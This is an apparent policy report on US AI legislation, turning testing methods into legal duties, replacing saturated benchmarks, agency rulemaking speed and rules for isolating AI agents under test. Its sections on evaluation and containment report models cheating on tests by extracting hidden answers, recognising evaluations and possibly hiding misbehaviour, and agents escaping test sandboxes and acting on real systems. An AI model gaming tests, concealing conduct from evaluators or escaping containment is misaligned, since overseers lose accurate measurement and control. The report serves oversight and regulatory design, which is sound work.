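Broadband Breakfast describes a narrower House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. After a covered incident, DHS could order a slowdown or shutdown. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach might meet neither condition, and DHS could not fix that by writing a broader rule.

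### Stricter state laws

The sponsors of FRONTIER have changed their approach to state laws twice. The June draft would have displaced, or preempted, state rules on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The July bill dropped the three-year limit but covered a narrower set of state rules. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary listed the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws among those the bill would override. Trahan's November outline would preempt only state laws that protect people less than the federal one.

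None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". In their September letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies warned Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

The choice matters for updating the duties because a state legislature can act when a federal agency does not. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said of the three-year period at a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

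CCIA's Matt Schruers argued on the same panel for one approach that companies could follow in all 50 states. He said that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most, and cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do it. Fewer small companies would face this problem under a frontier AI law, because few of them train models with 10^26 operations. But even a large developer cannot obey two contradictory laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

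A federal floor also requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report a broad range of incidents, and a state gave them 72 hours to report a narrow range. The state law would have a stricter deadline but narrower coverage. If the federal agency later cut its deadline to 48 hours, the state law would be weaker in both respects and might be displaced without either legislature voting again. A bill that creates a floor should specify whether courts or the agency make this comparison, and whether they compare whole laws or one duty at a time.

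### Other proposals

Anthropic's draft bill would let the regulator revise the least. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the version leaked in October would never let the Commerce Department set standards for outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would register with the department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Because the draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, argued that a law displacing many state protections should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would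 revise the preemption language.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed more. In a November 30 post described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he called for mandatory safety thresholds and for government authority to block models found unsafe. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. His proposal is an early outline, and an agency could adjust the wait only if Congress left its length to regulation. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, considers any such slowdown insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

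Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would have NIST write standards. According to MeriTalk, it lists the escape of autonomous agents from secure test environments among the risks those standards should cover, so NIST could directly address how developers isolate their tests. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the Commerce Department write and revise testing regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

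### Could any of them become law?

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by the count of Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes there. If President Trump vetoed the bill, Congress could override him only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour.

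If Congress does not pass MONITOR and FRONTIER before its current term ends in early January, the bills will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. SAFE's sponsors have not formally introduced it. It is the only one of the three bills with current sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican.

Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back. The administration's main alternative is a voluntary accord he signed in September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord does not rule out future regulation but relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence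 Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire their external auditors.

This arrangement can change faster than any statute, since the White House can ask the companies for something new at any time. It may also give auditors experience that a later law could draw on. But a company that ignores a voluntary request breaks no law, and a future president could drop the accord. Schiff doubts that voluntary commitments can last while companies compete. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he says that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind, so all companies need common safeguards.

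Public opinion favours some action. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Legislators cannot infer from that result which agency should set standards, or how strict they should be. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework, in which the administration called on Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs down, among other aims. He added that it may be hard to do this and still convince voters that a bill addresses all their concerns.

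Preemption could be the hardest part of any compromise. Obernolte backed a single national standard in July and has not joined a revision that lets stricter state laws stand. Lieu, who enters the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. If Democrats accepted preemption to win Republican votes, the federal agency's power to revise developers' duties would matter more, because states could no longer use stricter laws to make up for outdated federal standards.

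## How can a testing practice become a legal duty, and how is it replaced when it fails?

An agency with the power to set testing duties still needs tests that are good enough to require. Companies and researchers invent most of the methods, and few of those methods have become law. One that has travelled most of the way is elicitation, the drawing out of a model's full abilities:

1. Researchers and developers noticed that ordinary testing underestimates models.
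2. Other companies took up the method. Seven of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) included it. METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own.
3. A government institute tested models this way itself. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. A model without safeguards is less likely to refuse a task that it could complete.
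4. Public bodies wrote the method down. CAISI included it in draft guidance in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which nine countries and the EU support, gave outside evaluators more detailed advice in July.
5. A rule called for it. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign it to run evaluations of this kind. California's SB 53 still leaves the method to the developer.

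Popularity alone is a poor reason to move a method from one step to the next. Each step calls for its own evidence.

| Step | What the evidence should show |
|---|---|
| A company or researcher proposes the method | It measures the intended ability, and the result holds outside the test |
| Other companies adopt it | It works on other developers' models at a cost they can bear |
| A government institute repeats it | A separate team gets a similar result |
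| A standard describes it | Testers who had no part in inventing it can follow the text and get that result too |
| A rule requires it | It still works when companies have a reason to game it |

Validity is the hardest to establish. A multiple-choice exam on computer security is easy to run, but a model may know the answers without being able to break into anything. The International Network warns that evaluators who rely on automatic scoring may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily mark. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that even a realistic test may reveal little about how a model behaves outside it. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that results vary more when evaluators test a system of several agents rather than a single model.

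Two laboratories can also give the same test to nominally the same model and get different scores. They may allow different numbers of attempts, or use providers that run the model at different quality. In its document, the network therefore asks evaluators to record the exact version and settings and keep full logs. It also asks them to adjust their instructions to the model on one set of questions and report results from another, typically the last 20–30%. Otherwise they may fit the instructions to the questions and overstate what the model can do. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, propose statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score. An agency could use such an analysis to decide whether two developers' results really differ.

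A large developer can usually pay to run the full version of a test. If nobody else can afford to, the agency will have to take the developer's word for the score. The network leaves open whether evaluators may use cheaper versions that need less computation.

A test that worked well in research may stop working once the law attaches consequences to the result. Developers may train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST started a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text.

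Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January announcement of CAISI's draft, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The network's document leaves out attacks on safeguards and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which a serious hacking test would raise. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, sets out four stages for designing a custom assessment. All three documents explain how to build or choose a good test, but none makes a particular test official.

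Legislators can also create a duty before the methods it depends on exist. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She found that its main duties depended on methods nobody had developed, including an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. In her view, a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds no one until there is a way to measure it. If Congress displaced state laws before the methods existed, developers could spend years with neither state duties nor binding federal ones.

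### Which practices are common enough to require?

An agency could start from METR's December 2025 comparison of the published safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia.

| Practice | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
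| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set times for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

An agency could require the practices in the first four rows without surprising many companies. But the companies agree less than the numbers imply, because they use the same headings for different commitments. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's includes meaningful help to a PhD-level expert who is developing a new threat. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because the science is young. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response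 for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise finds that company frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating a risk. An agency could therefore easily write a rule that every developer must have thresholds, but it could not rely on common practice to decide where to set them.

Full elicitation may be the most important practice in the table to require, although it is the least common, and companies commit to it in only seven policies. A capability threshold doesn't protect anyone if the developer's tests are too weak to show that a model has reached it. An agency that required only what most companies agree on might adopt the thresholds without the testing needed to make them work.

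METR counts what companies have written, which can differ from what they do. Also, none of its nine headings covers how to keep a test from harming outsiders, which was one of the most urgent problems in the field by the following summer.

### Why is it dangerous to name a test in law?

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and selected 500. In each problem, a model must fix a real fault or add a feature in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the new code works. OpenAI has used progress in this kind of work to help judge how dangerous its models are. A legislator in 2024 could reasonably have thought the benchmark good enough to put in a statute.

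OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems. Some tests, for example, rejected working code because it didn't use a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

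The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them, so the rate across all 500 problems in the benchmark is probably lower. But it still amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the total. Suppose a statute had restricted any model that scored above 90%. A model that could not solve the faulty problems honestly could score at most about 84%, so the restriction would never apply to it, however capable it became.

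A model that had already seen the answers could still reach the statute's threshold. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The statute would therefore have restricted models partly based on what their training data contained.

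Naming the replacement would not have helped for long. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass. A hacking test might age differently from these coding benchmarks, but it also depends on secret answers and automatic scoring, so it could have the same faults.

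A test can also produce several results for one model. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

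| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the standard count. It would be far ahead on the most generous count. If a law required extra safeguards above a time horizon of 50 hours, whether the law applied would depend on how cheating was scored. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

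Even a change in statistical method can move a model across a legal threshold. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' results, which fell by up to 20%. A model that had scored 14 hours could have dropped to 11.2. A law requiring extra safeguards above 12 hours would then have stopped requiring them for that model, even though it was no safer than before.

### What if the model recognizes the test?

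A sound test can still mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. The International Network treats such awareness as a threat to validity because the clues that reveal a test are unlikely to appear in real use. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the network cautions that a model may recognize a test without writing about it, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

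Volkswagen's engineers had to cheat deliberately on emissions tests, but training alone might lead an AI model to behave better when tested than in normal use. The developer could then honestly submit a misleadingly good score, and if the rule relied on that score, the agency would have no reason to look further.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it. If later models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether they have, because the tester would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

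An agency should therefore require evidence from use as well as from tests. It could require developers to monitor the models they use inside the company, report any remarks the models make about being tested, and compare how the models behave in tests and in use. A large difference would cast doubt on the test even if nobody could explain the cause.

### Three ways to write the duty

The duty to test for cyber capability could take any of these forms:

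- **Named test:** "The developer shall run Test A and shall not release a model that scores above 60%."
- **Property and list:** "The developer shall show, using a test on the agency's current list, whether the model can take over a defended network without human help."
- **Safety case:** "The developer shall give the agency a structured argument, with evidence, that releasing the model will not create an unacceptable cyber risk. It shall not release the model until the agency accepts the argument."

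A legal duty that names a specific test gives developers the most certainty. They know what to run and what score to stay under, and an inspector can repeat the test. But when the test stops working, developers are still required to run it. Replacing it would take a new law if a statute names the test, and usually a full rulemaking if a regulation does.

Under the property-and-list wording, the duty remains in force even if a test becomes unusable. An agency can remove a test whose answers have leaked and accept another without changing what developers must prove. Whether this requires a full rulemaking depends on the list's legal effect and on what the statute allows.

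An old test could stay on the list simply because nobody removes it. Developers would then choose the easiest accepted test and cite the list if anyone objected. The agency could give each entry an expiry date, perhaps 12 months after approval, so that a test lapses unless the agency reviews it. It could also keep the power to reject a result when the logs show cheating.

The property may be too vague to enforce, because a "defended" network could belong to a small office with a firewall or a bank with a full-time security team. Khan points to a similar problem in cybersecurity law, where officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed a reporting act in 2022. The agency would need to say what kind of network it means and revise that description as defences improve.

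A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence. For a hacking risk, the developer might cite tests to argue that the model cannot take over a well-defended network. If it can, the developer would have to argue that safeguards stop nearly all attackers from using that ability, citing the results of attempts to get around them. The developer might add that staff would detect a successful misuse quickly and could shut off access. The agency would look for the weakest part of this argument. If one test had failed to elicit the model's full ability, the first claim would lose its support, but the others might still hold.

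METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. It set aside the time-horizon figures and used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. Under a rule that accepted only the broken time-horizon test, METR could not have reached a judgment.

The same example shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI supplied those other scores, and it had the right to block METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusion at OpenAI's request, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency judging a safety case would also depend on the developer's evidence unless it could demand records and run its own tests.

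Developers would also find it harder to predict what the agency will accept, and two examiners might judge similar arguments differently. Delay is another risk. Khan notes that OpenAI's framework would let a developer release its model if CAISI did not finish an evaluation by the deadline. If a safety-case rule had a similar deadline, an overworked agency would approve models by default. Without a deadline, the agency could hold back a safe model because it had too few staff.

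The property-and-list wording therefore suits dangers that have a working test. A safety case is better for dangers that no single test can capture, such as loss of control, and it gives the agency something to judge when no test exists. The safest place to name a specific test is in guidance, where a mistake is easy to correct.

### Replacing a cyber test that has become too easy

As an invented example, suppose the agency accepts one cyber test, in which a model attacks copies of 40 company networks. A developer whose model breaks into at least 20 must add stronger safeguards before release. Within a year, the newest model from every large developer breaks into at least 38. Evaluators would call the test saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

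The agency first has to find out why the scores rose. The models may have improved, been trained on the answers or exploited a fault in the test network. Examiners could read the logs for signs of cheating and write new exercises of the same difficulty. If a model breaks into 39 of the old networks but only 22 of the new ones, it was probably trained on some of the answers.

If the models really have improved, the test still shows that all of them have the ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and developers should keep those safeguards. But the agency can no longer tell which models could also break into a power grid, so it cannot decide which need still more protection.

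The agency therefore needs a harder test, which it should check before requiring. CAISI could run the old and new tests on the same models, including older ones, and measure how well skilled people do on the new exercises. Two outside laboratories could then repeat the work. Comparing the models' scores on the two tests would also help the agency set the new threshold. Under the no-backsliding rule in the model clause, every model that needed stronger safeguards under the old test should need them under the new one, unless the old score came from leaked answers or cheating.

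Next, the agency would publish the date the old test stops counting. Developers in the middle of an evaluation might get 60 days to finish it. The agency would also have to decide whether to retest models already in use, because a model that looked acceptable on the easier test might not on the harder one. The agency could not order a retest if the duty applied only before release.

Keeping the new exercises secret would protect them from leaking into training data, but a company that failed a secret test would have no way to show that the test was wrong. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. The agency could let a few outside engineers inspect the exercises under confidentiality rules and publish each set when retiring it.

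The rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores suggests that an agency should start preparing harder exercises early. A test that loses its value in eight months would be out of date long before the next review in an 18-month cycle. With harder exercises in reserve, the agency could replace the test as soon as scores began to cluster near the maximum.

### Creating a duty to isolate tests

In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. The incidents did not all have the same cause, and a useful duty has to address each cause.

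SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* distinguishes two of the failures. In one, an outside evaluator set up an environment incorrectly, so a network that should have been closed could reach the internet. The other was the July breach of Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In a third case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access to measure their full abilities. The agents took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*.

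A rule that only required hacking tests to be disconnected from the internet would have addressed the wrongly configured network. It would also have stopped the British institute from running its test in that form. But the internal test was already meant to be isolated, and the agents got out through the service that supplied it with software packages. The developer could have believed it was complying until the agents escaped.

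Complete isolation also has a drawback, because evaluators who close every difficult route in advance may underestimate what the model could do for a real attacker. Diario TI describes a proposal to test in stages. Evaluators would start with simulated networks, move on to monitored environments with decoy data and approved targets, and allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases. Those cases would need an explicit list of destinations and a person's approval for risky actions.

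Techniques for containing agents predate the 2026 incidents. UK AISI had already published tools for isolating agents under test, with separate virtual machines for the most dangerous evaluations, and was testing whether agents could escape. The incidents made containment urgent enough that the American government wrote guidance on it.

On October 16, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents.

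The practices assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their environment. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists these measures among others:

- give each agent access only to what its task needs, and route any outside connection through a monitored gateway
- keep agents away from the monitoring systems and their logs
- place "canaries", signals that alert staff when an agent has left its permitted area
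- shut down an agent that goes out of bounds, and pause similar ones
- before restarting, check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. An agency could gather the missing evidence from these attacks and from replaying past incidents. Before requiring a set of controls, the agency could ask whether they would have stopped each known escape, whether a separate team can confirm that, and how much useful testing the controls prevent.

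A binding rule might then require developers to prevent agents under test from acting on any system whose owner has not agreed to take part. The agency would keep a list of minimum controls, such as monitored gateways and tested shutdown procedures, and update it after incidents. Following the list should count in a developer's favour, but it should not excuse a developer that knew of a gap in the controls and carried on.

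The rule must also cover tests that a contractor runs for the developer, because one of the failures began in an outside evaluator's environment. A statute that places duties only on frontier developers could make them responsible for their contractors' tests. It would not apply to a government institute that tests models itself, so the institute would need its own matching rules.

Records deserve as much attention as barriers. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs to find the three in which its models had reached real systems, according to SC Media. If evaluators recorded the exact configuration of every run, a company that discovered a faulty setup could find the affected runs much faster. It could not rely on the affected organizations to report the problem, since two of those Anthropic contacted had not noticed it.

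The October practices ask organizations to notify affected parties and to share information with the government about incidents and near misses. Organizations can decline, except where other laws already require reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued in a statement that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate.

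The guidance could affect developers even if no agency turns it into a rule. According to National Law Review, it is likely to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies said it was not legal advice.

An agency could make recordkeeping and incident reporting binding first, because neither requires agreement on which barriers work best. Developers should also have to record and report near misses. If an AI agent gets through one barrier and is stopped by a second, the agency could use the report to strengthen the first barrier before anyone outside the test is harmed.

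## How fast can an American agency change a binding rule, and how often should it?

Federal agencies published their ten containment practices about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the practices are voluntary. To make any of them binding, an agency would normally have to use notice-and-comment rulemaking, which dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, notes that the act also covers changes to existing rules. An agency therefore usually has to repeat the whole procedure to correct one number in a testing rule.

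### From first draft to court

Suppose Congress had given the Commerce Department the power to regulate how developers test their models. To require developers to keep agents under test away from other people's systems, the department would take these steps:

1. Staff collect evidence, get their leaders' approval and draft the rule, along with a preamble that explains the reasons for it.
2. Economists estimate the rule's costs and benefits and compare it with alternatives.
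3. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of the White House, reviews the draft.
4. The department publishes the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
5. The public sends in comments, often over 30 to 60 days.
6. The department answers the important comments and changes the rule where they persuade it to.
7. OIRA reviews the final version, and the department publishes it with the date on which it takes effect.
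8. Companies and others with a stake in the rule can ask a court to strike it down.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes most of this sequence in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The economic analysis is most demanding for rules that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A containment rule for a handful of developers might cost less than that, but OIRA could still review it for raising "novel legal or policy issues".

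OIRA generally has 90 days for each review. The Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical review at 60 days and slow ones at 120 or more, so two slow reviews could take eight months. The reviews also change rules. Of the rules GAO studied, OIRA reviewed 12, and agencies then changed 10 of those, including the legal text of five. One change to a dietary supplement rule cut the time companies had to keep reserve samples from three years to two. A similar change to an AI rule might shorten the time developers have to keep test logs.

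Agencies do much of the work on a rule before the public sees a proposal, partly because of the courts. Pierce explains in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that judges reject a proposal if it does not foreshadow the final rule or leaves out data the agency later relies on. The agency therefore needs a nearly finished rule before it asks for comments. If an AI agent escaped from a test network in an unexpected way during the comment period, the Commerce Department might have to publish a second proposal before it could address that kind of escape.

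Answering comments takes longer than it used to. In 1959 the National Park Service could finish a rule with one sentence saying that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words about the comments on a rule for signs and structures in a single Washington park, according to *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012).

A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For most major rules, the wait is 60 days so that Congress can review them. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies allowed too little time for about a quarter of the major rules they issued between January 2021 and January 2025. A lawsuit does not usually suspend a rule automatically, but a court can suspend the rule while hearing the case or later send the rule back to the agency.

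### Has rulemaking slowed to a crawl?

Many legal scholars believe that courts, the White House and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies can no longer make necessary rules in a reasonable time, a problem they call "ossification". Yackee and Yackee tested this idea on rules from the Interior Department, which manages public land and protects endangered species. GAO studied 16 rules from four agencies. Pierce relies on a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings by Wendy Wagner and colleagues. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* is by Public Citizen, which wants stronger regulation. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that ossification is "hardly a government-wide problem".

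| Source | Rules studied | Period measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | Proposal to final rule | 65% within one year, about 90% within two |
| GAO | 16 rules issued 2006–2008 | Start of work to final rule | Just over 4 years on average |
| Wagner and colleagues, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA rulemakings | Start of work to final rule | On average, 4 years before the proposal and 1.5 after |
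| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules | First listing in the federal agenda to final rule | 2.4 years on average, but 3.4 for rules finished in 2015 |

Yackee and Yackee did find a slowdown. Before 1976 the Interior Department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, and afterwards only about 40%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year and completed nearly the same share of its proposals. Fewer than 1% of its rules took five years or more. They had reached a similar conclusion about all active federal agencies in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders, whose answers suggest that state agencies also issue many rules. That is mildly encouraging for California's plan for baseline safety standards.

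The usual explanations for delay are also open to dispute. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

Pierce accepts that agencies make most rules quickly. He objects that Yackee and Yackee measured time from the proposal and counted minor rules together with important ones. He thinks ossification affects the roughly 100 economically significant rules that agencies issue each year. He concedes that nobody had systematically measured the total time for a large sample of such rules.

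The two sides mostly disagree about which rules to count. A first federal safety standard for frontier developers would be technically difficult and contested, so it would probably resemble Pierce's slow cases. Replacing one accepted hacking test with another might be more like a routine rule.

GAO's sample is too small to represent all agencies, but two of its cases are useful comparisons. The Transportation Department took about 23 months to set requirements for human space flight, another young industry with few companies. It took about 28 months to set a fuel economy standard for light trucks, although that standard was one of a series that began in the 1970s. Only eight of the 28 months fell between the proposal and the final rule, so experience seems to have helped more with the public stages than with the preparation.

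An AI agency would have a lot to prepare before it could write a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* explains that the federal car-safety regulator may need to do complex technical research to get enough data for one. If CAISI had already tested a containment method and outside laboratories had repeated the tests, the Commerce Department could start with that evidence.

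### Faster routes and what they cost

An agency can skip the proposal and comment stages for "good cause", when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It often does this by issuing an interim final rule and taking comments afterwards. A separate waiver removes the normal 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The Commerce Department used such a waiver in October 2023 for an interim rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, as *Legal Considerations* describes.

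Agencies usually know less about the effects of such a rule. A later GAO review looked at major rules issued without a prior proposal between 2013 and January 2025, and found that agencies reported the economic effects of only 66% of them. Agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim final rules, but by then companies were already spending money to comply, and the agency had less reason to reconsider.

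A court can also strike down a rule if it finds that the agency lacked good cause. An escape that exposed a dangerous flaw in every developer's test network would probably be a strong case for good cause. The general speed of AI progress would be a weaker one, because an agency that knows its tests stop being useful within months can plan to replace them. But Van Arsdale and Frazier cite an agency that relied on the good-cause exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm sales, because it could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. An AI regulator might make a similar argument about a list of known attacks that changes every week.

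An agency can make an uncontroversial change through a direct final rule, which it publishes alongside the proposal and withdraws if anyone seriously objects. This would work for correcting a scoring error but not for tightening a threshold, since at least one developer would probably object.

Guidance is usually faster still, but developers can decline to follow it. If the agency punished a developer merely for departing from the guidance, a court could find that the guidance was a binding rule made without the required procedure.

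Congress can set a deadline for a final rule, but agencies often miss deadlines. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the Federal Aviation Administration met legislative requirements in half or less of its rulemakings. A deadline can also pull staff away from more important work, and it only helps if missing it has consequences. Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the original compute threshold would have stayed in force if the state agency had not replaced it by January 2027. A stricter default would give developers a reason to want the agency to finish on time, but it could punish them for a delay they did not cause.

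Congress can also set a shorter procedure for one kind of rule. For a new hacking test, it might allow 30 days for comments, require a decision 30 days later and exempt the rule from White House review. Developers would have less time to find faults in the test, and other federal agencies would have less opportunity to object.

Pierce gives an extreme example of a light procedure. In 1852 Congress created a board to make safety rules for steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but no federal court could review them. Pierce credits it with taking all the necessary actions within five years. A modern AI company would object strongly to this arrangement because it could not ask a judge to correct a mistaken rule.

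### Why a regulation must cite a fixed edition

Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that a federal regulation must specify which edition of a standard it incorporates and cannot update automatically when the standard changes. If a regulation required developers to follow version 1.0 of a private standard for hacking tests, it would still require version 1.0 after the standards body published version 1.1 to correct a scoring fault.

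This restriction protects the comment process. If each new edition became binding automatically, a private committee could change companies' legal duties without any public notice from the agency. The agency therefore normally has to amend its regulation to adopt a new edition, even when nobody opposes the change.

Congress can pass a statute that adopts future editions of a reference work, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to Congress. For example, federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, which its publisher revises.

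Under the toy safety law mentioned earlier, a revised private standard takes effect 180 days after the standards body notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission decides within 90 days that the revision would not make toys safer. Congress could do the same for AI tests. If the agency were overworked, new tests would still take effect by default, but it might fail to stop a weak one in time.

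### How old is the evidence behind a rule?

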